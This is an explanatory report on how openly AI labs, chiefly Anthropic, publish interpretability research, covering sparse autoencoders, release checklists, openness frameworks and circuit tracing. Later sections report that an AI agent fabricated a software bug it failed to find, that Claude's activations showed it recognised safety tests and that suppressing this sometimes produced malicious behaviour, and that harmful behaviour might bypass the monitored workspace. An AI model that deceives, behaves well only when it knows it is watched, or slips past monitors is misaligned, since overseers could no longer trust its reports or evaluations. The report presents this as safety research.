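# How openly AI labs and nonprofits publish interpretability research

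## What can be released with an interpretability result

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. The field exists because developers don't write those computations by hand. They design a training process that sets the network's parameters (its "weights", often billions of numbers), and the resulting system can translate text or write code without its developers knowing how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual approach as reverse engineering in three steps: take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

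Openness matters most when people test a result. A company that trains its own models can look inside them at any time, while everyone else depends on what it releases. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, publish a good deal of interpretability research but usually don't release the models they studied. How much an outsider can check then depends on what else the lab releases with the paper.

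### Features and the tools that find them

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations, and most interpretability work starts from these. A single activation is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that appear to represent one recognisable concept, such as a city or a bug in a piece of code. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, even though its most popular tools are designed to find them.

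The best known of those tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the SAE produces an approximation of it:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature (a list of numbers as long as x), each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training reduces both the squared error between x and x̂ and a penalty that grows with the total feature activity. The penalty drives most of the f's to zero, so only a small share of the features is active on any piece of text.

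*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the medium-sized commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It also responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model wrote, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

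A transcoder is a tool related to the SAE that imitates a layer's computation by predicting its output activations from its input activations. This lets researchers link features across layers. An attribution graph is a diagram of those links for a single output, showing which features influenced which others between the prompt and the model's answer.

### The release checklist

Seven things can accompany an interpretability result, and together they make a checklist for comparing one organisation's openness with another's.

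1. The write-up. A reader can follow the argument and judge the examples that the researchers chose to show.

2. The full method, meaning the equations, settings and data handling in enough detail to re-implement the work. Templeton and colleagues print their training objective, the weight they gave the sparsity penalty and the size of each SAE, so another group can build something similar for a model of its own. Wherever a detail is missing, that group has to guess.

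3. The code. An outsider can rerun the procedure without guessing, and can look for bugs. This assumes that all of the code is there. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that code is largely unrunnable if it relies on libraries that only one organisation has.

4. Trained interpretability artefacts, that is, the finished SAEs and transcoders as distinct from the code that trains them. These save outsiders a large bill, since an SAE typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. They also let everybody discuss the same features. The interpretability company Goodfire made a release of this kind when Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, published SAEs for two of Meta's downloadable models.

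5. The weights of the studied model. With these an outsider can compute the activations for any text and change them while the model runs. Nothing else on the list allows a direct check of the original claim.

6. The model's training data. This lets researchers ask where a feature came from. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements which their data mentioned often almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. They could not tell how far this depended on the data behind Claude and how far on the data behind the SAE, because the two mixtures were very similar. An outsider with both datasets could vary one and hold the other fixed.

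7. Negative results. These show whether a striking demonstration is typical, and they spare other groups the same dead ends. *Scaling Monosemanticity* contains some. Claude could list every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

### One feature in a closed model

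The bridge feature is a good test of the checklist because Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model. Anthropic sold access to its answers but did not let anyone download its weights. Templeton and colleagues call the model proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They say that for the same reasons they withheld its size, left the units off certain plots and used a simplified version of its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens).

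"Scaling Monosemanticity" makes two specific claims about its Golden Gate Bridge feature. When the feature is active, the bridge or something related is present in the text, and raising the feature's activity changes what Claude writes in a matching way. The paper also makes the broader claim that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find interpretable features in large commercial models.

Outside readers who have only the paper can judge whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is a fair label for the feature by reading the excerpts that activate it most strongly and a random sample of others. They can also see how the researchers measured the fit. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored roughly 1,000 activations against a rubric, and the strong activations matched the label much better than the weak ones. The paper's caveats include that the researchers picked this feature partly because it was easy to interpret.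 But readers cannot test the feature on sentences of their own. This is a limitation because the researchers had trouble measuring how reliably the feature responds when a text mentions the bridge.

With the code, she could run the same procedure on a different model and see whether it finds readable features there too. That would help her check the broader claim about SAEs. It would help very little with checking the claims about this particular feature, because the procedure needs Claude's activations, which she doesn't have.

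A trained SAE is mostly two large tables of numbers, so an outside researcher who had it could measure the angles between feature directions without running Claude. She could then check some of the geometry in the paper, such as whether the features closest to the bridge feature include Alcatraz and the Presidio (both in San Francisco). She would still have to take the labels on trust, because they come from the texts that activate each feature, and checking those requires running Claude. Releasing the SAE would also reveal the model's width, because each feature direction has as many entries as the list of activations it describes, and Anthropic had decided not to disclose the model's size.

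With Claude's weights and the SAE, she could test both specific claims directly. She could feed in sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge, other red bridges and garden gates, and then turn the feature up and read the output. The weights alone would be nearly as good, but she would have to train her own SAE. Its bridge feature might not match Anthropic's, since Sharkey and colleagues note that the features an SAE finds depend on its training data. Ordinary paid access to Claude would not be enough, because it returns only text and doesn't let users see or alter the activations.

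### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means getting the same result from the original code, data and model. Replication means testing the same claim with new code or on a different model. A failed reproduction is a fairly serious problem because it suggests an error or an undisclosed step. A successful one shows that the result is real for that model, though it may not hold elsewhere. Replication tests whether the claim holds more generally, but a failed replication is much harder to interpret.

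When research is done on a closed model, outsiders can usually only try to replicate it on another model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) set out to test Anthropic's claims about Claude 3 Sonnet without access to Claude. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with downloadable weights, and SAEs that another group had already trained on it. They openly state that they had to assume universality, the idea that different models develop similar features.

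The basic results held up. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to "coffee" and "espresso", and also worked in German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Other features worked less well. One in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff" and therefore also to "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

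It is unclear what the coffin result implies for Claude. Anthropic's largest SAE had about a thousand times as many features as each of the Llama SAEs, and a finer SAE might separate concepts that a coarse one lumps together, but Claude's features may also have the same flaw. The favourable results are just as hard to apply to Claude. A well-behaved coffee feature in Llama makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but only a reproduction could confirm anything about the bridge feature.

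### Open weights and fully open models

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and inspect them. That is enough for most of the work described so far, at least for researchers who can afford to run the model. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's series, needs at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost $200,000 or more upfront, not counting servers. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer, which probably helps explain why so much outside research uses small models.

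A fully open model comes with the data and code used to train it, as well as its weights. The Linux Foundation supports a standard for distinguishing these models from ones released with only their weights. That standard, *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), lists 17 components of a model's development and sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below it.

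| Class | What the developer adds | What an outsider can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, summaries of the model and its data | Run, study, modify and redistribute the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, plus the evaluation data | Test the developer's performance claims and debug the model |
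| I, Open Science | Training datasets, data-processing code, a detailed research paper, weights saved partway through training | Audit the whole development process and attempt to train the model again |

The saved intermediate weights are especially useful for interpretability because researchers can use them to see when in training a feature first appears. According to a presentation of the framework at FOSDEM, a European open-source software conference, the top class, Class I, allows "reproduction of a similar model", but not necessarily an identical one.

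White and colleagues' framework separates completeness (which components a developer releases) from openness (whether the licences let people use them freely). A release qualifies for a class only if every required component has an open licence, except training datasets, which may have any licence or none. Meta's Llama 2 licence fails this test because it restricts how people may use the model. The licence seems to matter less for checking an interpretability claim than whether researchers can download the model, since they can examine activations under fairly restrictive terms. Under the framework, developers classify their own models, and others can dispute the result.

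OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) treats the meaning of "open source" AI as unresolved and considers component-by-component measures like this framework probably the better approach. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI is stricter in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). He calls open weights alone "open distribution" and wants Class I to be the standard, though he would accept a thorough, auditable account of the training data in place of the data itself. Few developers meet that standard. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, found many models with open weights but far fewer with published data and methods. It cited OpenAI's gpt-oss models as an example, since they have open weights but minimal disclosure otherwise. The exceptions include EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo, both developed by nonprofits.

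The framework grades models, not research about them, so it cannot replace the seven-item checklist. Its 17 components do not include trained SAEs or records of failed experiments. A lab could release a Class I model and keep its interpretability work on that model secret. Anthropic did the reverse when it explained its SAE method in detail but did not release Claude's weights.

### Who does the research

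*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, who come from most of the kinds of organisation relevant to this report. Some work at frontier labs such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which earn money from their models and have competitors who would like to know how they built them. Others work at nonprofits such as EleutherAI or in university groups, which mostly study models that others have released. Goodfire is a venture-backed company whose investors expect a return, so it may have tools and methods to protect even when the model it studies is public.

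Equal scores on the checklist don't show equal willingness to share, because a group without a commercial model has less to withhold. A university team that studies Llama gets credit for open weights that Meta released, while a frontier lab would have to give away its main product to get the same credit for its flagship model. Labs do have some choice, though, because they can study an open-weight model instead of a flagship, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope, its collection of SAEs for the Gemma models.

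Besides commercial secrecy, another reason to withhold results is the risk of capabilities spillover, the use of published safety research to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. Sharkey and colleagues list better network design among the possible uses of interpretability, so some spillover would be unsurprising. Researchers dispute how much has occurred and whether it justifies publishing less.

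## Anthropic's studies of Claude: published methods, withheld models

Anthropic publishes its main interpretability papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which dates from December 2021. The name refers to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and circuits, groups of connected features that carry out a task together. Anthropic explains there that the team would previously have submitted such work to Distill, an online journal for interactive machine-learning articles, but Distill had gone on hiatus, so the team made web pages instead. The team wanted to keep the interactive format, which gives readers more evidence than a printed figure can. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for instance, readers can click on a feature's number to see a random sample of the texts that activate it.

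### Papers and lab-meeting notes

Alongside its long papers, the team posts short notes called *Circuits Updates*. It asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and warns that it will probably never write some of them up as papers. The team called the notes monthly in the September instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), but they appear less regularly. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated list of the site's posts, lists eight notes for 2024, seven for 2025 and none between 26 November 2025 and 1 June 2026. The notes resumed with the May instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which still had the lab-meeting request at the top.

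This format has the advantage of speed. The April instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described the training method used in "Scaling Monosemanticity" almost a month before that paper appeared. It also contains results that were probably too small or too disappointing for a paper. Two tricks for reviving features that never activate had not improved the team's SAEs. A new training objective, which took account of how each feature affects the model's output, produced features that looked about as good as the ordinary ones, and the team suggested that someone else might want to pursue it. They also concluded that SoLU, a change to network design that Anthropic had published in 2022 to make models easier to interpret, had been the wrong approach, which could save other groups a good deal of work.

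Anthropic's studies of Claude do not go through outside peer review, so no independent referee can insist on another experiment or hold a paper back. Independent experts were also scarce in 2024. Anthropic estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team, so roughly a third of the best-qualified reviewers worked at Anthropic.

Anthropic has published some mistakes. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, its first paper on the site, the team misunderstood part of how the two-layer models worked, as Anthropic cofounder Chris Olah has acknowledged. A bug in a library he had written caused the error. Referees might well have missed it too, since they rarely rerun an author's code, but anyone who wanted to check would have needed the library.

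### From a one-layer model to a commercial one

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, which they considered roughly the simplest language model that nobody understood. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, the kind of mixture that SAEs are meant to separate. The group trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. They put the features of 90 of these SAEs online, along with the texts that activate each feature and the feature's effect on the model's next-word predictions. They also included an appendix of advice for people who wanted to train their own SAEs.

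Bricken and colleagues also explained why one of their approaches had failed. They had tried to build networks whose neurons each stood for one concept by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. Suppose that four concepts are equally common and each predicts a different next word, but the network has only one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds to a single concept, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss (the error score that training tries to reduce) is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two concepts, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes concepts, because its loss is lower.

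The 2023 release does not appear to have included code, or downloadable weights for either the SAEs or the transformer. This mattered less than it would later, because an outsider could train a close substitute and test the claims on it. The model's training text was the Pile, a public collection that the nonprofit EleutherAI had assembled, and a one-layer model takes little compute to train. Such a test would still be a replication, but if it failed, the difference between the two models would be an unlikely explanation.

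Outsiders could train a close substitute for the model in Anthropic's 2023 paper, "Towards Monosemanticity", but not for the one in "Scaling Monosemanticity", which followed seven months later and studied the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using. The published numbers also became harder to use. The 2023 paper reports that its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had between one and 256 times as many features as the layer had neurons. The 2024 paper gives the SAE sizes (about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features) but not the model's width. Someone who trains an SAE on Llama therefore can't tell whether it is finer or coarser than Anthropic's relative to model width, which would be one of the first things to check if the results disagreed.

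The published training method also had problems at this scale. In the April 2024 note, Anthropic wrote that fewer than 1% of its features were dead, meaning that they had not activated over 10 million samples, and that it had trained SAEs with several million features without issues. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, 2% of features were dead in the smallest, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Anthropic disclosed both sets of figures, and the April note had warned that its way of choosing starting values might cause problems in very large SAEs. But a group that relied on the note when budgeting for a large SAE could have wasted a lot of computing time.

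### An error in a published recipe

The team's next full recipe, meant partly to fix the dead features, appeared in the January instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) as a starting point for external groups. Among other changes, it added a small penalty on inactive features to bring them back into use. The recipe includes nearly everything needed to write a new version, including the number of examples per training step (32,768) and the default learning rate (0.0002), which controls how far each step moves the weights.

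It also contained a mistake, which Anthropic later corrected with a notice at the top of the page. An SAE's feature directions make up its decoder. Each direction is a list of n numbers, where n is the number of activations the SAE reads at once. Before training, the recipe fills these lists with random numbers between −r and r. Anthropic first gave r as 1/n, but the correct value is 1/√n.

The two values differ by a factor of √n. For a model with n = 4,096, the published range was about ±0.00024 and the correct range is about ±0.0156, which is 64 times as wide. The error affects the length of every feature direction at the start of training, which is approximately r√(n/3):

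- with r = 1/n, about 0.009
- with r = 1/√n, about 0.58

In the April 2024 recipe, the team had set this length to between 0.05 and 1. A reader who calculated the length and remembered the older note might have become suspicious. Otherwise the mistake was hard to notice, because an SAE with the wrong starting range still trains, and researchers would probably blame a disappointing result on their own data or model. In an ordinary SAE, the recipe also copies the decoder's starting values, rescaled, into the encoder (the half that computes the features), so both halves began 64 times too small.

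It isn't clear how much harm this did. The recipe's optimiser can move each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, so training could in principle close the gap in about a hundred steps. But the team thought another of the recipe's starting values was important for avoiding dead features, so a wrong starting value might not be harmless.

The corrected text still has at least two inconsistencies. In one place it says good values for the main sparsity penalty are "around 10", and in another it gives 20 as a reasonable default, which leaves outsiders guessing about a setting that determines how many features are active at once. It also gives decoder dimensions that don't fit the multiplication in which the decoder appears, but this is harmless because a program with mismatched dimensions usually stops with an error message.

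If Anthropic had released its code, anyone could have spotted the wrong range immediately by comparing the published formula with the line Anthropic ran, and the code would have cleared up the other two points as well. The team had asked readers not to treat these notes as mature papers, so a few slips are forgivable. But the note was the fullest account outsiders had of how Anthropic was training SAEs at the time, and people were meant to build on it.

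### Garcon and TransformerLens

Researchers also need software that lets them read and change a model's activations while it runs. This software is awkward to build for a large model spread over many processors. Anthropic described its internal tool for this, Garcon, in December 2021 but did not release it. The company did release the code for PySvelte, a small library for interactive diagrams.

The description was still useful. Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, later wrote TransformerLens, a free library that does a similar job for open-weight models. Its documentation credits Garcon as the inspiration for its core features. Garcon's ideas therefore reached the public without any code from Anthropic, although Nanda's time at the company may have helped.

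### Two studies from 2026

Anthropic released considerably more with its largest interpretability paper of summer 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) draw on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing happens in separate specialised systems, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a shared "workspace" that all those systems can read. The researchers argue that Claude has something with a similar function, a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

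Their evidence comes from a new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which estimates what a model is disposed to say on the basis of its activations partway through the network. It works in three steps:

1. Take a layer and measure how a small change in each of its activations changes the activations at the end of the network, both at the current word and at later ones.
2. Average these measurements over many texts. This gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer.
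3. Multiply the layer's activations h by J, then apply the model's usual final step, which turns activations into a score for every token: scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

Here norm rescales the activations, W is the model's own table for converting them into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. On one question that takes two steps of reasoning, the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The researchers also tested whether these intermediate words affect the answer by swapping one for another inside the model. The final answer changed to match the new word more often than when they made the same swap with two older methods.

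Gurnee and colleagues released code for computing and applying the lens, pseudocode, and the prompts from the main experiments. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of open models, hosts a working version of the lens. The researchers' list of releases does not include the SAEs and transcoders they used in several experiments. The weights of the models they studied, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, are not public.

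The lack of trained artefacts matters less here than it did in 2024. A large SAE takes a lot of compute to train, whereas the standard J-lens needs only a thousand short texts, and a version made with ten already beat the two older methods. Anyone with a model's weights can make a lens with little compute, so the code is most of what they need. Outsiders still can't make one for Claude, because Anthropic withholds the weights.

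A failed replication on a small open model would be hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large, fully trained commercial models, and they say they don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, a less reliable one or none at all. If an outsider finds no workspace in an 8-billion-parameter model, that may only mean the model is too small.

One of the paper's most practical results is even harder to check. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give an ethical reflection when interrupted mid-task. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection from the model's activations, the score rose to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25.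 This is good evidence that the training worked through those directions. On a second test, of deception in role-play, the removal undid only part of the improvement. An outsider could try the same training on an open model but can't repeat the removal on Haiku without its weights.

Anthropic did arrange a kind of outside review. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the experts it invited to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion in late May and early June with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project. Anthropic was still changing its report at the time, partly in response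 to their queries. Dehaene and Naccache marked the passages of their commentary that deal with findings made after their first draft.

Publishing the comments is in some ways better than ordinary refereeing, since journals often keep referees' reports private. But Anthropic chose the commentators. Although they could judge the reasoning and suggest experiments, they couldn't repeat the measurements independently, because only Anthropic could run new tests on Claude.

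A smaller study from the previous month is easier to check because it used an open model. The June instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports work from the Anthropic Fellows Program on a practical problem with SAEs. An ordinary SAE lists the active features for every token, so a long conversation produces thousands or millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. The researchers instead averaged the activations over a whole turn and trained an SAE on the averages. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and a public dataset of a million chatbot conversations.

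In one conversation, the model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the correct answer is 88). The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, preferred the new features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. Picking a particular turn out of a group of ten succeeded 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the ordinary ones. An outsider can download the model and the conversations, train both kinds of SAE, and pay to use the same judge for as long as Anthropic offers it.

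The four studies compare as follows on the release checklist.

| Item | One-layer model, 2023 | Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, July 2026 | Qwen 2.5 7B, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Short note and a longer paper |
| Full method | Yes, with training advice | Mostly, but without the model's size | Yes for the J-lens | In the longer paper |
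| Code | Apparently none | None | Yes for the J-lens | Not mentioned in the note |
| Trained artefacts | Features to browse, apparently no SAE weights | Features to browse, no SAE weights | SAEs and transcoders not listed | Not mentioned in the note |
| Weights of the studied model | Apparently none | None | None | Yes, from Alibaba |
| Model's training data | Yes, the Pile | None | None, but the experiments' prompts are public | None for Qwen, but the SAEs' data are public |
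| Negative results | The failed attempt to build mixture-free neurons | Dead and missing features | Unreadable outputs and failed swaps | Worse at identifying a particular turn |

Anthropic has become more willing to release code, at least for a method that others can run on their own models. But it has not released the weights of any Claude model in these studies, including its work on attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and on natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in sentences.

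### How Anthropic decides what to publish

The clearest public account of Anthropic's policy is a forum comment from March 2023. A reader had suggested that some interpretability research should perhaps stay private, because other groups were using it to design more efficient models. Olah replied that Anthropic doesn't consider any research area "blanket safe to publish" and weighs each release's expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Difficult cases go through a formal review for infohazards, meaning information that can do harm simply by spreading. He declined to explain what the company considers safe to publish, because he thought a detailed discussion would be irresponsible.

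That reason is fair enough, since a detailed list of dangerous topics could itself help someone find them. Without the list, though, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic follows its own rule. If the company never publishes a study, they don't know whether the study failed the review, seemed too minor to write up or was commercially valuable. Olah doesn't mention commercial interests in his comment, but Templeton and colleagues gave competition as one reason for treating Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary. That reason applied to details of the model and not to the research method, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but Anthropic evidently considers more than safety.

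Two anonymous staff accounts are consistent with this. In late 2023 a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff told an outside researcher that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. In 2025 a lead researcher told the same person that staff were generally very free to publish, and that teams weighed how useful a result would be against the effort of writing it up. If that is right, much of the unpublished work may be unpublished because nobody had time to write it up. However, both accounts are second-hand, and both speakers were describing their own employer.

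Anthropic does not appear to have published more detailed criteria since 2023.

### Interpretability in system cards

Closed weights matter most when Anthropic uses interpretability to support a claim about the safety of a product. It makes such claims mainly in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that it publishes when it releases the model. In the June 2026 note, Anthropic describes how its researchers use SAEs for this work. They start with conversations in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the features that were active. Some of these features reflect broader tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers can then look for the same features in other conversations or build attribution graphs from them.

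For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the team used contrastive prompts to narrow the search for features. In general, this means comparing prompts that bring out a behaviour with similar ones that don't, and keeping the features that differ. This is a sensible way to handle a huge number of features, though the result depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Anthropic says its workarounds have had varying degrees of success.

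Such evidence can reveal things that ordinary testing misses. Gurnee and colleagues found that during some safety tests Claude's activations contained words like "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. If a model behaves well partly because it knows it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

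Customers who doubt an ordinary test result in a system card can often write a similar scenario and run it on Claude through paid access. But they can't look for the concept "fake" in Claude's activations or remove it, so they have to trust Anthropic's account of this internal evidence, which is most valuable when behavioural tests are least reliable.

Readers should probably give more weight to a worrying finding than to a reassuring one. When Anthropic reports that its own model recognised a test or concealed something, it goes against its commercial interest, and a single clear example can be informative. A report that researchers looked for signs of deception and found none is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how hard they looked and whether their tools could have detected it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so automatic that it bypasses the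 workspace, and that the J-lens can miss a plan whose central idea has no single-token name. They do not think monitoring the workspace would be enough on its own.

Anthropic could make these claims easier to check without releasing Claude. It could publish the prompts behind each finding, as it did for the workspace paper, and list the features it examined but found uninformative. Temporary access to the model's activations would let outside auditors do more, because they could try prompts Anthropic had not chosen.

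## Circuit tracing: results on a closed model, then open tools

Anthropic developed circuit tracing on a closed model and then helped outsiders use it on open-weight models. In March 2025 it published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model at the time. Nine weeks later, anyone with a web browser could run a version of the method on a small open-weight model.

Circuit tracing links the active features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only lists. The resulting attribution graph covers a single prompt and the word the model predicts next.

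### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, outline the method, and a companion paper by Ameisen and colleagues has the details. A transformer contains attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron), which process the information at each word. Circuit tracing swaps the MLP layers for something readable and leaves attention alone. It takes six steps:

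1. Train a replacement. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read what enters one MLP layer and help to predict the output of that layer and all later ones. The one for Haiku had 30 million features. A model needs this step only once.

2. Run the prompt and record the gaps. The transcoder's predictions are never perfect, so the researchers add "error nodes" that contain the difference between the real output and the predicted one. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of the computation the features miss.

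3. Trace the influences. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and treat them as fixed. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain that once attention and a few rescaling steps are fixed, the input to each feature t is a plain sum:

   input to t = Σ (activity of feature s × weight from s to t) + contributions from the prompt's words and the error nodes + a constant

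   Each term gives the strength of one arrow in the graph, and a computer can calculate it exactly.

4. Prune. The full graph is too dense to read, so the researchers delete nodes and arrows that hardly affect the answer. In one example, Hanna and colleagues keep enough nodes for 80% of the total influence and enough arrows for 95%.

5. Label and group. People read the texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a name and merge features that do similar jobs.

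6. Test on the original model. The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the real model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of a sentence, but not why the attention layers moved it there. Some of the tests in step 6 are also stronger evidence than others. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a feature, they held the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer matched the graph automatically. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answer. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

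### The findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained both a shortcut and a two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

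The interventions supported the two-step route. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals led it to give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The same swap worked with places that aren't US states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention.

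More surprisingly for a model that produces one word at a time, Haiku sometimes appeared to plan rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word, but only if the researchers did it at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

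The published examples are selected successes, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. They report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried and call the examples existence proofs. The Dallas example is good evidence that Haiku can reason in two steps without writing them down, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so. Readers can explore the full graphs behind the published cases on the web, but they can't choose their own prompts, which would be the obvious way to learn about the other three quarters.

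### The release of May 2025

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that builds attribution graphs for open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library while in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, two researchers from the Haiku study, mentored them. At release, the library worked with Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b.

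Decode Research, the group that runs Neuronpedia, built the web interface. Neuronpedia began as a place to look up features and now displays work from across the field. Its list of hosted releases includes work from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba. Visitors can type a prompt and get a graph in a few seconds, without installing anything or owning a graphics processor. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, counted almost 5,000 graphs after the first fifteen days. The total had passed 7,000 by early August, so much of the early traffic probably came from curiosity.

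Anthropic did not release Haiku's weights or its 30-million-feature transcoder, and it seems not to have released the original code either. Circuit-tracer is the Fellows' new implementation, which runs by default on TransformerLens, the public library that Garcon inspired. Checking it for bugs therefore doesn't check the code that produced the Haiku results. Anthropic did release the interface its team had used to annotate graphs.

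The first version also depended on a competitor for its Gemma graphs, which used transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained and published as part of Gemma Scope. The Fellows later trained more, and by November 2025 the library had transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues say the largest model in earlier open-source work of this kind had 2 billion parameters.

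Gemma-2-2b is small enough to fit on the free GPUs in Google Colab, but the larger supported models need up to 40 gigabytes of GPU memory.

### What recurred in small open models

Hanna and colleagues replicated two of the Claude experiments on Gemma-2-2b. In the first, they gave Gemma a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found Texas features in its graph. Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their usual value. "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. Changes this large push a model well outside its normal range, but a general disturbance would be very unlikely to make California's capital the top answer.

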